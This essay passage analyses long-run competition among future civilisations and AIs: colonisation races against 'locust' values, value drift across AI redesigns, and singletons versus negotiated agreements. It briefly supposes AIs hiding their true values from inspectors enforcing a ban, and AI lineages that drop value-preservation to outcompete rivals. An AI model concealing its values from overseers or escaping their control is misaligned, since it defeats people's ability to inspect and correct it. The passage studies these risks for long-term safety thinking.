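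The model needs many generations for selection to work, and crossing 10 billion light-years in hops of 10 light-years would provide a billion. But *Relativistic Colonization* recounts an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Selection could do very little in so few steps. *Space races* notes, however, that this plan isn't designed for speed, and that competition within a civilisation might lead to a different one. A group that wanted to arrive first might prefer Hanson's short hops if they were faster.

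### A galaxy for one per cent

Carlsmith uses the colonisation race as an example of a negative-sum dynamic. Suppose one civilisation wants happy lives and another wants paper clips. They could get 50 galaxies each, but if they race, each burns 30 and has only 20 left. Both would gain by agreeing to slow down.

Locust-like values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, create a different problem. Carlsmith imagines locusts that arrive in a galaxy and burn all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Even a civilisation that wanted paper clips would object, because it would need the galaxy's matter to make them. The locusts have no use for a galaxy except to burn it, so nobody can offer them anything in return for slowing down. Copying them doesn't seem to help either, because a civilisation that wanted to create happy lives would have nowhere to put them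 if it burned every galaxy it reached.

A 1 per cent advantage is far larger than Shulman's trillionth. If the two sides start a million light-years apart, the slower one ends up confined to a sphere about 100 million light-years across, less than a ten-millionth of the volume within reach.

But patience helps even here. Half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer 21 per cent of its radius. Good colonists could burn galaxies as fast as the locusts for the first 79 per cent of the way and then stop burning them. Half their territory would remain unburned, minus a thin strip along the border that the locusts would take by moving faster at the end. If the locusts held the other half of the universe, about a quarter of everything would go to good uses. The waste would be terrible, but a quarter is still a great deal. Shulman similarly says that colonists have no reason to burn the last places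 they reach.

The 1 per cent may also be unrealistic. Nothing travels faster than light, so a probe that already flies at 99.9 per cent of that speed can gain only another 0.1 per cent, however much fuel it burns. Locusts could still save time by spending less of it at each stop. Carlsmith says that he isn't an expert on the physics and that the outcome depends heavily on it.

The process that produces real competitors may also never produce locusts, since few people would pay for a fleet of probes that did nothing except spread. Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly unfair, because he took the behaviour that everyone else would agree to avoid and imagined someone who wanted it for its own sake.

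Selection might gradually produce competitors who want the race to continue. In Hanson's race, the first colonists may all regret the rush. But those who care most about living well keep falling behind, and after enough generations the colonists at the front could like speed for its own sake. Nick Land claimed that every final value began as a means to something else, and speed would be an example. A race that everyone wants to stop can therefore become one that its leaders want to continue. Similarly, the island's rats could have saved art only while most of them still loved it.

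Carlsmith came to regret the word "locust" during the talk because it makes such beings sound like mindless pests. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would be highly intelligent, and perhaps conscious if consciousness comes with intelligence. They might also form varied ecosystems instead of repeating one design everywhere. He still thinks there is enough of a chance their world would be very bad that people shouldn't simply let it happen.

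### Other handicaps

Postponing enjoyment doesn't work for every value. Someone who thinks it wrong to lie can't make up for years of lying by being honest later. Carlsmith lists several such ways in which a good agent could be at a disadvantage:

- It may refuse to lie, steal or break promises when a rival would.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny.
- It may have to protect something fragile, such as human bodies.
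- It may spend more on making sure its values don't change.
- Bad values may be easier to persuade people of.
- It may stop to think about whether a plan is right while a careless rival carries it out.

Some forms of restraint would require less sacrifice than they appear to. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the sun's light, so AIs that had the rest of the solar system could leave the planet to people and lose very little energy. But people would still be easy to threaten, and an AI that cared about them might give up a great deal to save them.

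Honesty can also be an advantage, since partners who can recognise a cheat will avoid him. Many bad agents would also have handicaps. A religious fanatic may refuse useful technology, and an AI that wanted paper clips might devote as many resources as anyone to preserving its goal. The strategy-stealing assumption is most plausible as a claim about a typical rival. It almost certainly doesn't hold for every possible rival, and over a long enough competition the few exceptions could matter most.

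People also have to choose to compete. In the discussion of his post, Christiano said he was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to some AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. A commenter raised a related problem, which is that a deferential AI will go along with its owner's mistakes, while a rival with no owner will do what works. Christiano replied that a deferential AI could still use all its skill to follow a request such as "make me money, and keep me in control of it". That would deal with ordinary business mistakes, but not with an owner who doesn't care what happens in a thousand years.

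### Whether defence is easier than attack

Some people worry less about locusts because they expect defence to be easier than attack in space. Stars are far apart, so an attacker has to carry everything it needs, while the defender has a whole star to draw on. Whoever settles a star first might be able to keep it by using a small part of the star's resources for weapons.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80 per cent and concluded that releasing locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. That estimate is too optimistic even if the 80 per cent is right, because strong defences protect galaxies that are already settled but don't stop locusts from reaching empty ones first. In the example above, the good colonists kept only a quarter of the universe even though nobody attacked them.

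Defence may also be harder than it seems. The most efficient structures for using a star's energy might be enormous and unable to dodge attacks. It may also be possible to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If so, a group with hardly any resources could ruin the universe. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence will win. If defence doesn't win, good colonists would have to keep building weapons, and locusts would have no reason to agree to limits on weapons, because building them is a way of growing.

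### Fixing values in place

A patient agent has to keep the same values for billions of years. If they change along the way, it may no longer want to stop and create happy lives when it arrives.

Computers have a great advantage over animals here, because they can compare copies and correct errors. Suppose each bit in a program has a one in a million chance of changing in a year. If a probe keeps three copies and corrects any bit that differs in one copy from the other two, the chance of an uncorrected error falls to about three in a trillion. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI doesn't have to age, and if its goals drifted, its owners might be able to restore an earlier version.

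Checking each copy against the original bit by bit protects a program that stays as it is, but an AI that never improves would probably fall behind. A new design can't be checked this way, since it is supposed to differ from the old one. If each redesign has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving an AI's values, the chance that they survive 1,000 redesigns is 37 per cent.

An AI could check more carefully that each successor shares its values, but that takes time. Suppose each new version is twice as capable as the last. A careful AI produces one every ten months, while a rival that doesn't mind what its successors value produces one every nine. After seven and a half years the rival is twice as capable as the careful AI, and after 75 years it is about 1,000 times as capable. Competition would then favour AIs that care less about preserving their values, and their values would keep changing.

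The rival's lead would disappear if both reached the best designs that physics allows, because there would be nothing left to improve. So values may be hardest to preserve while technology is advancing fast. But Assadi points out that rapid change has also protected people from selection, because what gives a country an advantage in one century may be useless in the next. If technology stopped changing, selection would have unlimited time to favour whatever worked best, unless the competitors' values no longer varied.

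Permanently fixing values would preserve bad ones as well as good ones. A slave-owning society with this technology could have kept slavery forever, and most people alive today probably hold some views that their descendants would be ashamed of. Someone might instead fix a procedure for revising values, but rivals could still gain by skipping the revision.

### Three ways to stop

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers won the fights over it. Nobody could have prevented this, because no one at the time could make a worldwide agreement.

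Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or a defensive advantage large enough for each society to ignore its neighbours. If at least one of these is necessary to prevent it, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the others have failed, should put the chance that all three are missing at 12.5 per cent. To bring that below 1 per cent, they would have to give each about a 79 per cent chance. The chance of an evolutionary future could be higher still, since a world government might exist and do nothing about competition.

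A world government is one kind of singleton, the single highest-level power that Nick Bostrom thought might be the only protection against a future without consciousness or joy. A democratic federation, a dictator and Alexander's Gardener would all be singletons, and so might a set of rules that nobody could break.

Countries might create a singleton voluntarily, or one of them might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of the world economy to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to perhaps 95 per cent. But a country that started at 15 per cent and outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would reach about 76 per cent. That might still be enough to conquer the rest, but nuclear weapons let much poorer countries defend themselves.

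A singleton would also have to last. If it ruled for a million years, that would be about a thousandth of the billion years or so that the Earth may remain habitable.

A narrower option is to ban certain kinds of agent and let everyone else compete. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing any values except locust-like ones. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be much smaller if only a few kinds of agent had to be stopped.

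If Shulman is right, however, such a ban would be hard to enforce. Good colonists could copy locusts until the end of the race, and until then nobody could tell them apart by watching what they do. The authorities would have to inspect an AI's values directly, and the AI might have good reason to hide them. Even a few mistakes could defeat the ban, because an escaped probe would be hard to catch. If one escapes at 99 per cent of the speed of light and another sets off after it ten years later at 99.9 per cent, the chase takes 1,100 years. The first probe could have landed and multiplied long before that. Hanson (2008) argues that the character of space's settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

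Agreements among many powers would avoid giving anyone complete control. Countries have made such agreements before, including one to stop using the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Assadi thinks technology could remove some of the reasons such agreements fail.

One reason is that the two sides don't know how strong they are. Say two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it. If both know that the first has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 60 from a war and the other can expect 20. Any deal that gives the first between 60 and 80 is better for both. But if each believes that its own chance is 70 per cent, each will demand at least 60, and no deal is possible. Revealing military secrets might correct the mistake but would also help the enemy. Assadi suggests that cryptography could one day let a state prove how strong it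 is without revealing anything else.

The other reason is that states can't bind themselves to keep their promises. AIs that could show each other their code might do better, and so might AI developers if outsiders could check that they were keeping their agreements. Neither would help with a rival that prefers the race to any agreement.

### What a singleton could get wrong

Carlsmith compares trying to prevent dangerous competitors to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. People who favour central control tend to imagine the version they would like best. They may instead get a totalitarian state, or an incompetent one that lets nobody try anything new.

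Past tyrannies have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or a foreign power defeated them. A singleton with loyal AIs might face none of these dangers. It could also make an honest mistake, such as deciding that some kind of AI could not suffer, and there would be no other society whose experience showed that it was wrong.

How much risk is worth taking depends on what competition would leave. Count the best possible future as 1 and an empty one as 0, and suppose unrestrained competition would lead to a future worth $q$. If an attempt at restraint has a chance $p$ of producing the best future and otherwise produces nothing of value, it is worth making when

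$$p>q$$

Someone who thinks competition would leave a tenth of the possible value should accept any plan with more than a 10 per cent chance of success. But a failed attempt could be worse than nothing. If it would lead to a lasting tyranny as bad as the best future is good, counted as −1, the condition becomes

$$p>\frac{1+q}{2}$$

and the same person should demand at least a 55 per cent chance. So even a great pessimist about competition could reasonably reject a singleton if it might be a cruel one.

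Hanson rejects Alexander's Gardener for roughly this reason. He says he might accept the gamble if he were sure every alternative was worth almost nothing, but he thinks that is far from true. Competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years, including at least half a billion years of animals with brains. He believes that those animals, and the hundred billion or so people who have lived, had lives worth living on average. He sees no good reason to think competition would destroy all this more reliably than an all-powerful AI would.

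Hanson's main argument is that a world government would have no competitor to replace it if it decayed. Large organisations tend to decay from within as rules pile up and insiders protect their positions. When this happens to a company or an empire, others replace it. Hanson argues that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust solution to this problem. He also thinks that central rulers might prevent people from settling distant places because the settlements would be hard to control.

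This is a serious objection, but no world government has ever existed to test it. Every government that decayed had rivals, and some decayed partly because of the strain of fighting them. A singleton could also allow much competition beneath it. Assadi's definition of an evolutionary future leaves room for companies that compete for customers and politicians who compete for votes, as long as somebody set up the competition for a purpose. Regions could try different laws and copy the ones that worked. But such competition would replace bad companies and regional governments more easily than it would replace the people at the top, whom Hanson worries about.

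Hanson's claim about animals is more doubtful. Many species produce thousands of young, most of which die within days. If these animals can feel anything, it is hard to be confident that their lives are good on average. Even if he is right, animals competed with bodies and brains that could change only slowly over generations, a limit AIs would not have.

### Values that change anyway

Hanson also doubts that it makes sense to preserve our values. He wouldn't consider it a disaster if his descendants communicated by text so much that they lost interest in sound and music became a minority taste. Nobody wants to fix people's taste in clothes forever, and everybody would object if their descendants cared about nothing except reproducing, so Alexander must want to preserve values at some level in between. Hanson complains that Alexander doesn't say which level, or why other people should choose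 the same one.

The complaint is reasonable, but Alexander doesn't need an exact answer. Someone can object to losing love and consciousness without knowing whether to object to losing music. Hanson's own forecast also puts much more than music at risk. He expects competition to produce descendants who directly and abstractly value reproduction, after which their values will no longer need to change. They would at least closely resemble Carlsmith's locusts, and if friendship or enjoyment stopped helping them reproduce, they would have no reason to mind losing it.

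Hanson (2003) wrote in an online discussion that without unified control over the universe, nobody takes over evolution in the long run. He would rather live with evolution than risk such control. To escape bad situations, he recommends innovation: people test a solution on a small scale, and others adopt it if it works. Innovation has often worked on problems that a small group can solve by itself. It would do little for the polluted lake, where the first farm to try a filter loses $299 a month however well the filter works.

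Even a singleton that controlled everything humanity had built might meet competitors it didn't control. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, estimate that rapidly expanding civilisations probably already control more than a third of the universe, and Hanson expects ours to meet one in roughly a billion years if it expands too. A civilisation that had spent that time suppressing its most competitive members might lose to one that hadn't. Carlsmith accepts that it could, but finds the reasoning behind the estimate too elaborate to rely on. He thinks the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of aliens is that life is extremely rare, in which case there may be nobody close enough to meet.

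If there are aliens, strategy-stealing could help against them as well. A singleton could spread and arm itself as fast as any rival and enjoy the results later, while forbidding its own members to compete. But messages between distant settlements would take thousands or millions of years, so it would have to trust settlers it could no longer supervise. That would be safe only if it had already found a way to keep their values from changing.
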